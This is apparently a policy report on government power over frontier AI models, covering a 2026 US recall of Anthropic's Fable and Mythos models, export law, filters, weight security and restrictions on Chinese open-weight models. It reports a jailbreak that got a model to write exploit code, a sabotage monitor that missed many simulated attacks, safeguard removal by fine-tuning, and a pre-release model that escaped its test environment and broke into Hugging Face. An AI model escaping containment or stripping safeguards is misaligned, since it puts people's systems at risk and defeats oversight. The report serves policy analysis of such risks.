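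Customers lost the models without notice. The State of AI, a small news site, reports that running sessions failed and that Amazon and Microsoft also removed the models from their services. Older Claude models still worked, but a writer for ServeTheHome, a computer hardware site, had to stop a software project because the older models were much less accurate at it. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued the government on 23 June, claiming "existential" harm. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) also reports that Britain's AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models. The order, which Lutnick justified on security grounds, therefore interrupted independent security testing.

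The shutdown ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and extended access to foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the next day Anthropic restored public access to Fable, which had been unavailable for more than 18 days. DW reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

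### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

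The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The regulation fits the order poorly because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

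A more basic problem with both powers is that they cover exports, and someone who sends Fable a question and reads the answer never receives the model. US law does treat some transfers inside the country as exports. For example, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California counts as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who never sees the weights, architecture or source code hasn't received a release of technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

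The government could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to the way engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form a computer runs. The regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the possibility of copying may not be enough. Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a stronger argument, that some answers could be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for building or using a cyber weapon. That might justify controlling those answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block such answers.

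Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible, while Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion's lawsuit might have settled the question, but Legion dropped it after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The next company to receive such a letter will have to decide whether to obey it without knowing if it is lawful.

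### A dispute about the facts

Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask.

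Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes repeating the Amazon researchers' work with other models. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If that is right, the reported technique added almost no risk, since an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other laboratories can repeat the test.

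Officials may have worried about what a better jailbreak would release. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. The worry about jailbreaks is reasonable for Fable, which shared Mythos's underlying model. It doesn't explain why Glasswing partners had to lose Mythos 5, because Anthropic had deliberately given them a version with fewer safeguards. Fear that the model would be diverted to foreign intelligence services might explain it, but the government could have removed only the partners it distrusted.

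On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether the department had applied the same standard to other models, including open-weight ones, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. A company, or a court reviewing the order, would need these answers to judge whether the order was justified.

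In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) criticises the process even if the danger was real. The government was apparently caught by surprise, relied on powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe releases if Congress sets out a transparent and fair procedure. The hearings in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would meet some of these objections, but its 45-day provisional orders would still allow an equally sudden 18-day shutdown.

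### What the recall achieved

The order shows that a government can take a leading closed model off the market in an evening. Compliance was nearly complete because Anthropic and a few large cloud companies ran all the copies. The order was also easy to reverse.

These results depended on circumstances that may not recur. Anthropic is an American company with American hosts, and it obeyed an order it considered mistaken. A closed developer in another country could ignore a US letter, although the government might still be able to block its service or pressure its suppliers. The government also hadn't published evidence that the shutdown prevented any attack. If H, the harm that Fable would have caused, was small during those 18 days, even perfect compliance prevented little. If H was large, other models could have caused much of the same harm, provided Anthropic's comparison is correct.

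Recall also becomes less useful over time. If officials had found the same fault five months later, an open-weight model with similar abilities might already have been available, and withdrawing Fable would have inconvenienced its customers more than attackers.

### Orders short of a recall

Most faults don't justify withdrawing a model, so a regulator needs milder options. To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. By the company's own figures, it stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, so customers usually get a worse answer instead of none.

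A filter that catches nearly all malicious requests can still block far more harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every million programming requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 99 of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It will block about 10,000 harmless requests, roughly 100 for each malicious one it catches. A regulator that demands a stricter filter should therefore ask how many malicious requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards for Fable that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

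**Records** let investigators look back after they discover misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and admits that this hurts it with customers. The ServeTheHome writer had been careful about what to send the model for this reason. A longer period would help with attacks that victims notice late, since the routine records would be gone if a victim noticed a break-in after six weeks. But it would also leave more private documents and unreleased code for somebody to steal.

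**Customer checks** might have made it unnecessary to cut off Americans in the June shutdown. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Anthropic says Fable has hundreds of millions of potential users. If each check cost $1, checking 300 million people would cost $300 million, and a 1% error rate would misclassify three million of them. Spies and criminals could also borrow or buy an American's account.

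Checking only those who want the riskiest abilities takes much less work. Glasswing's list of organisations was short enough for officials to review one by one. This approach disadvantages allies and capable people who aren't on the list, such as independent security researchers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models stunted allied countries' cyber capabilities. The first partners to get Mythos 5 back were American organisations.

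### What the developer knows and reports

All of these orders work better when the regulator knows what is happening inside the company, and most of that knowledge comes from the company itself. Herrera and Nolan describe a problem with the Glasswing list, in which Anthropic gave the government the names of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos. Officials approved the list, but according to the Washington Post, Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Officials still trusted Anthropic less after learning that it was working from a different list than the one they had approved.

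Officials learned of the Fable jailbreak through Amazon, which happened to be testing the model and to have a call with the White House. A regulator can't count on a large investor to report problems with its own investment.

Even an honest company may not know about all of its models' misbehaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the system that monitors Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage and other misbehaviour. Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and ran the monitor on them ten times. The monitor reliably caught only eight of the attacks and missed 20 of them in every run. METR, a non-profit research group, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. The attacks in these tests were deliberately difficult, so the results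 don't measure how much ordinary misbehaviour escapes notice. Still, because monitoring can miss misbehaviour, a regulator shouldn't treat an empty log as proof that nothing happened.

The main remedy is to give the government its own testers and sources. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would provide $100 million a year for CAISI. CAISI would have to compete for staff with companies such as Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single funding round. The draft's private verifiers would add fees and take up engineers' time.

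Employees are another source. Bullock points out that the draft protects those who report a breach of federal law, but not those who warn of a serious danger that breaks no law. Extending the protection would cost the government little. Companies would bear the risk that a mistaken report exposes trade secrets, which Congress could reduce by protecting only reports to a suitable agency. (Late reporting of accidents is a separate weakness, which depends on how reporting laws set their deadlines.)

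### Models used only inside the company

A recall order does little against a model that nobody outside the company knows about. Developers use their strongest models internally while they test and improve them, and those models can cause harm before release. In July 2026, a pre-release OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Congressman Ted Lieu's office writes in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

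Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, the bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order leading developers to install a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Some products already have such controls. For example, the software company MuleSoft sells one that targets the resources an AI agent needs to keep working. But a switch helps only after somebody notices a problem, and in this case the models had four days before anyone did. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that mandatory switches are not a simple fix.

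A law could instead require that, before using a model above some capability threshold internally, developers notify the government and let evaluators test the model, as under the draft SAFE AI Act. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has published a guide to reporting the risks of internal use, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

Such a law could require a lot of testing. If five developers each adopted a new internal version every month, evaluators would have 60 models a year to examine, but the two teams in the earlier example could examine only 26. They would have to limit full tests to versions that were clearly more capable than the last. Testing would also delay safety researchers who need the new model. Evaluators would learn commercial secrets that rivals and foreign governments would like to have.

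### Stolen weights

A government can recall a closed model only while no one but the developer and its hosts has a copy. If thieves took the weights, an order like Lutnick's would cut off only the paying customers. No theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but that is only partly reassuring, because a company might fail to notice a theft or keep it quiet.

Export law offers little protection against the theft of model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put the weights of certain advanced closed models on its control list. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. A similar rule today would bar a company from sending its weights abroad without permission, but it would do little to deter thieves, who are already breaking the law. Rozenshtein warns that it could also keep foreign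 employees away from the weights, including researchers needed to fix security problems.

Technical protection is more promising, partly because weights are such large files. Suppose a model has two trillion weights of one byte each. A thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than 18 days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way. The limit also slows engineers who have a good reason to move a model between data centres, and it won't stop an employee who can raise it or walk out with a storage device.

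A regulator could require such limits, restrict how many employees can reach the weights, and hire attackers to test the defences. Defences against the best-equipped attackers would cost far more and take longer to build. Anthropic sells Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which probably means protecting the weights in more places than using a single host would. Using fewer hosts would be safer, but customers would have less choice and a single failure could affect more of them.

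Several state laws also require developers to report the theft of model weights. A prompt report would at least give defenders the kind of warning they get before an open release.

### Companies the government depends on

A regulator may hesitate to punish a company whose models the government and much of the economy rely on. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over military use of Claude. Yet Transformer reports that the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies adopt Mythos, and that National Security Agency staff were impressed by it. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick end to the Fable dispute because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The order also conflicted with the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs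 into Trump's export controls* (2026) observes.

The June order is evidence that officials will act against even a company valued at $965 billion. It doesn't establish that they could sustain the pressure. They lifted the order within three weeks, but they may have got what they wanted, since Anthropic had by then changed its safeguards and made promises.

Officials may also punish a company for the wrong reasons. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The label and the Fable order came from different departments using different powers, so the ruling doesn't show that the order was retaliation too. But companies that expect retaliation may tell officials less, which would make the shortage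 of information worse.

Smaller penalties would help with both problems. If a regulator can fine a company, stop it from adding customers or suspend a single ability, it doesn't have to choose between a global shutdown and doing nothing. Smaller penalties are also easier to match to the offence, and courts can review them at a normal pace. But fines have to be large to matter to companies of this size, and a regulator needs lawyers and time to defend each one.

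The government can also reduce its dependence by using several suppliers, as a draft White House memo directed agencies to do. But it then has to pay for more contracts, security reviews and staff training, and sometimes accept a weaker model. Switching also takes time. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, about three months after expelling Anthropic, which it had publicly declared a security risk, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, leaving up to a third still dependent on the company.

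## Enforcing rules once weights are public

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can't take the model offline with a single letter, as Lutnick did with Fable. It can still give orders to the sites that distribute the files, the companies that run the model, the businesses that build on it, and anyone it can find who modifies the model or uses it for crime. Each of these orders leaves some copies in use. US officials have been weighing several of these options since July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored near the best American models on many tests and cost much less.

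### Who is still within reach

**Download sites** are the easiest targets for enforcement. Hugging Face is an American company and would probably delete a file soon after a lawful order. But the order wouldn't affect copies already downloaded, hosted on Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or passed directly between users. It might also miss altered versions. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that derive from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the site would have to decide which of them an order against Qwen covered.

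Delay makes a takedown less useful. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of three million downloads a month, an order issued six weeks after release would come after about 4.5 million downloads. Many of those would probably be automated or repeated, but a few hundred independent copies are enough to keep a model in circulation.

No study appears to have measured how much misuse falls when a host removes a model. When the American company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face in August 2024, an identical copy soon appeared on the same site under another account. A legal ban would probably work better than this deletion did, because nobody had ordered Hugging Face to keep the model off its site. Researchers could find out how much better by tracking downloads, new copies and traceable misuse before and after a removal, and comparing them with the figures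 for a similar model that stayed up. For now, the best available evidence is the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that removal deters casual users but not determined ones.

**Cloud hosts** matter most for large models such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. If a government told American hosts to stop offering the model, the large hosts would obey, and their customers would lose access that day. Some would move to Moonshot's own service or to a host in a third country. Others could rent machines from an American cloud company and load the weights themselves. The company might not notice, because it doesn't normally inspect what its customers run.

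Most businesses that use a model would comply with a ban on it, because they have lawyers, auditors and reputations. They might keep the files on their servers, but few would risk prosecution to save money on customer service. But an inspector could have trouble identifying the model inside a finished product. For example, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and customers wouldn't necessarily have known.

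A rule for **people who modify models** must specify how much change triggers it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that European guidelines put a developer's duties on someone who modifies a model only if the modification is significant. Removing the safeguards takes a few dozen training examples and a few minutes, which is far too little computation to count as significant. A law could instead prohibit anyone from publishing a version without safeguards. Companies and researchers who upload under their own names would probably obey, but anonymous modifiers could publish elsewhere.

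Governments don't need a new order against criminals, because breaking into a network is already illegal, with or without AI. The difficulty is catching them. A closed developer may have logs linking an account to an attack, but someone who runs the model at home leaves no such record with anyone else. Police might find the weights on a seized computer, but by then they have already identified the suspect some other way.

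### Kimi K3 and the proposed restrictions

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. During those eleven days, it controlled the model much as Anthropic controls Claude. British and American government testers published an evaluation on 23 July, so they knew something about the model's dangers before the public could download it. But neither government had the power to delay the upload.

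American officials had already considered restricting Chinese models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans, all blocked by officials who worried about stifling innovation. Kimi revived the discussion, partly because some of those officials had left. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 by training on its answers, and Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened to sanction companies that did this on a large scale. Both men took care not to attack open weights as such, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

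| Measure | Whom it would bind | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Adding developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Americans who supply the listed developer | Dropped in 2025; threatened again in July 2026 |
| Executive order making hosts guarantee security and accept liability | US companies that host Chinese models | Dropped in 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | US companies, depending on the wording | Drafted in 2025, then dropped |
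| Official security warning | Nobody, though many companies would heed it | Dropped in 2025 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and companies that sell them software | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department | Proposed, not law, as of mid-October 2026 |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models in use | US companies | Under discussion in November 2026 |

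Observers disagreed in July about how close the government was to acting. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the government "seems certain" to blacklist some Chinese companies, while an official quoted in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (Schwartz) called the talks about Moonshot preliminary. The official was closer to right. In June the administration was already holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026). In August it finished its voluntary testing framework, which expressly says that nothing in it restricts open models after release (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). By mid-October it still hadn't blacklisted any developer over the copying allegations (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington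 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

The most recent idea is to require US companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites, which is milder than any of the 2025 plans except the warning. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. It also reports that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many different models, were Chinese, and that a US government website had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

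Blacklisting might have achieved less than both sides assumed. The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, although Axios describes blacklisting as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025. Z.ai has since published several of the world's best open-weight models, and American coding companies have built its models into their products. The Commerce Department's own testers downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face to examine it. A listing doesn't by itself stop anyone from downloading a model, but it can scare companies away from a developer and makes contracts with that developer riskier.

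The two bills would affect a narrower group more directly. The FIREWALL Act would make agencies remove Chinese models and stop buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 names ten Chinese developers and also covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, merging or training on their outputs. Government buyers can enforce such rules through contracts, since a supplier that lies risks losing the government's business. A company with both government and private customers might drop Chinese models altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of its product. However, proving that one model derives from another could be hard, especially if its developer trained it only on the other model's outputs.

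### What government testers found

The testers' results in July supported both concern and restraint. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes asking Kimi to build attacks using 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi got 32% of the available marks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at such work. But it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, which the leading closed models achieved for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

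The testers also had Kimi attempt a 32-step attack on the simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times. One success in ten is still worrying because anyone can run the model repeatedly, although the simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

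CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers more subjects. The closed models in these tests ran without their outer filters, so the scores reflect ability rather than willingness to help.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Building attacks on V8 | 21.4 | 57.2 | 40.7 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| Translating software (private test) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
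| Fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 89.6 | 81.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models at science questions and mathematics but was far behind them at attacking software. A rule meant to prevent such attacks by restricting every Chinese model that does well on general tests would therefore have restricted GLM-5.2 in July, even though it was a good tutor and comparatively poor at attacking software.

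CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack and gave no obviously malicious reason for it. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI treats these figures as a minimum for how often the model will comply, because anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals.

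The case for restraint has since weakened. Officials spent four months discussing how to respond to a model that was well behind at hacking, and by then anyone could download the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The case for limiting business use

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security and written by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, makes the best argument for restrictions on business. It starts by conceding that a sudden ban would fail. It proposes that the government test Chinese models, publish the results, turn them into standards, and then restrict the models that fail.

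Companies that run a Chinese model on American machines avoid sending data to China, but they still inherit the model's security flaws. Testers have found some Chinese models easy to hijack with instructions hidden in a document or web page. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A start-up that uses such code may later sell its product to a defence contractor, so a rule that covered only military systems could miss the vulnerable code.

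Another concern is dependence on Chinese models. Luong describes a feedback loop in which cheap models attract users, who improve and adapt them, which attracts more users. If American businesses build on Qwen or Kimi for long enough, they may have few good alternatives when a Chinese developer changes its terms. Kimi K3's licence already requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. That company's customers might never see the agreement.

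Those agreements also give Washington some leverage. A US rule could forbid them, which would cost Moonshot revenue and might persuade it to submit models for testing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a version of this that would let any model, Chinese or American, enter the market after passing safety tests. Some foreign developers would probably cooperate because they want American customers, but a developer that gives its models away to win influence would have less reason to.

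In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei addresses a different version of the proposal, a ban on business use. He argues that it wouldn't prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because law-abiding American companies rarely carry them out. He also says it wouldn't affect what worries him most, an authoritarian government that trains a powerful model and gives it only to its army and secret police. He writes that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that he doesn't want that protection. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

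He is right about criminals, but his argument doesn't apply to insecure code or dependence, because those harm the business that uses the model. Suppose Chinese open models cause 100 units of harm in the United States, and a ban on business use would prevent 80% of the harm to businesses and none of the harm from criminals. If 30 units fall on businesses, the ban prevents 24. If only 5 do, it prevents 4, and the higher prices companies would pay for other models could easily outweigh that. No one has published an estimate of the real split.

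The evidence on security flaws also varies between models. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When the testers developed new attacks, it resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models they tried, but not for as long as the American closed models. The CrowdStrike result came from a model released in January 2025. These differences are a reason to test each model rather than ban models by country of origin, which is close to what both Just Security articles recommend. Businesses can reduce some of the risks themselves. Thomson Reuters, for example, says it substantially retrained the Qwen model it uses and runs it entirely on its own systems.

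*Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests using the Commerce Department's programme for protecting technology supply chains. The department used it in June 2024 to prohibit the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and in January 2025 to keep Chinese technology out of connected cars. For AI, the department could use it to bar American companies from hosting particular models or sending requests to China. The Kaspersky ban weakened even the copies that people kept, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates from its maker. But a downloaded model would work just as well after a ban, although newer models may make it less attractive.

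### Developers abroad

A US regulator can't inspect Moonshot's offices in Beijing or force the company to pay a fine. The export-control order against Anthropic, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented, worked because the company and its main hosts were American. Export controls also restrict what leaves the United States, whereas Kimi's weights come from abroad. Washington can act only where a foreign developer needs something from Americans, such as customers, hosts, payments or chips.

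Of these, chip restrictions seem to have had the clearest effect so far. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. That might delay the next Kimi model, but the current one would still be available.

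China regulates its developers mainly for what their products tell the Chinese public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to people in mainland China. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. It must also prevent the service from producing content the state considers subversive. This helps explain why CAISI keeps finding the Communist Party's positions in Chinese models, even in English. The measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't seem to require a safety test before a company publishes weights for foreigners. American officials also worry about a 2017 law that obliges Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

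China may soon restrict exports of its models for its own reasons. Chinese officials have held private talks since June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable models inside China, and the officials hadn't decided as of July. The Chinese developer Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

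If China did adopt such a rule, it would apply to the leading open developers before they uploaded anything, which no American order can do. American businesses that depend on new Chinese releases would then have the problem that *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns about. People worried about misuse would get a delay without any American law, though Chinese officials would decide how long it lasted and which models it covered.

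### Encryption export controls

The US government has tried before to control files that anyone could copy. For decades it treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a State Department licence to export encryption programs. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him but gave up in 1996. The rules allowed anyone to export a printed book, so Zimmermann's supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe later scanned one version and rebuilt it.

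Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and an article explaining it. When officials told him he needed a licence, he sued. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled for him two to one. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained speech in advance because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline, and could refuse a licence without prompt review by a court. The full court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though its argument is influential.

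Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department, which had taken over the licensing, let him export a textbook chapter containing the code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In 2000 the government lifted most export controls on publicly released encryption source code. Later that year another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said judges should also consider what the code can do. It returned the case to a lower court without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

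Gomes uses this history to argue that controls fail on things that are easy to copy. They failed to contain encryption, and by 1999 American researchers had counted more than 800 encryption products made in other countries. But the controls did affect companies that obeyed them. For years American firms sold foreign customers software with deliberately weak keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in about eight days. People determined to use strong encryption could get PGP, while ordinary customers had worse protection. A ban on business use of Chinese models could have a similarly uneven effect.

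As files, weights resemble encryption programs in some ways. Kimi K3's weights would fill 2.8 billion printed pages at 1,000 numbers a page, but at one byte per weight they would fit on an ordinary four-terabyte hard drive. The bigger difference is the hardware needed to run them. PGP worked on any home computer, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Orders to hosts can therefore hinder the use of the largest models in a way that had no equivalent in the 1990s. Small models that run on a laptop are much more like encryption programs.

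The free-speech argument is weaker for weights than it was for source code. The judges in Bernstein stressed that they weren't protecting all software, and they left open the status of code that only a machine can read. Researchers do study weights, but nobody writes them to explain an idea or reads them to learn one. A court could still protect weights as speech but allow regulation because of what they do, as the Junger ruling suggests. A licence to publish weights, such as the MONITOR Act might require, would be easier to defend if officials had to meet clear standards and short deadlines and applicants could quickly go to court.

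Restrictions on Chinese models raise another free-speech question, because Americans have some right to receive foreign ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. A ban on Kimi because it repeats the Communist Party's views would invite comparison with that law. In January 2025, by contrast, the Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States, mainly because the app collected so much data about Americans. That reasoning would support a ban on Moonshot's own online service better than a ban on weights running on an American server, which needn't send any data to China.

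The supply-chain programme also faces a statutory obstacle, because it relies on an emergency powers law that doesn't let the president block imports of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to stop an attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody has yet tested whether weights are informational materials, and Congress could avoid the question by passing a new law, as it later did for TikTok.

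### Whether closing access makes things worse

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights can reduce safety. He thinks that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to unofficial channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western rules. Auditors who could see some of what users did before the restrictions then see much less. He also says that restrictions harm poorer countries. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs, so downloading a small model is often the only way to have one under local control.

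The mechanism is plausible. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 customers use a model through American hosts, and ten of them are criminals. After the government orders the hosts to drop the model, 950 of the honest customers switch to an approved one. Eight of the criminals move to a foreign host or their own machines, and two give up. If each criminal does equal damage, misuse falls by 20%, but investigators lose whatever logs the hosts kept on the eight who continue. If those logs would have helped police stop three of the eight, the order has made matters worse, since only two gave up.

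Gomes's evidence doesn't show which of these results is more likely. He cites smugglers who moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that people evade hardware controls. Yet he recommends regulating hardware instead, where the same smugglers would be a problem. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees used prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were ignoring a workplace ban, and the survey doesn't establish that they did anything more dangerous as a result. Hugging Face grew to more than two million models while the site was open, so its growth can't show what a restriction would do.

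Fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models as well as open ones, but a closed model's developer has more ways to respond. Researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could respond by inspecting customers' data or withdrawing the service, but Meta could do neither for downloaded copies of Llama 2, which the researchers also attacked.

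Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain. That cautious argument is sound, and it affects when any order to hosts should be issued, because customers are more likely to stay with supervised services if a comparable model is available at a similar price. In October the American start-up Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights for coding and agents, and Amazon's Ergo followed in December. Ergo was about three months behind the best Chinese open model, so for now a customer who obeyed a ban would often have to accept a weaker model or pay more for a closed one.

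## Published safety plans, incident reports and audits

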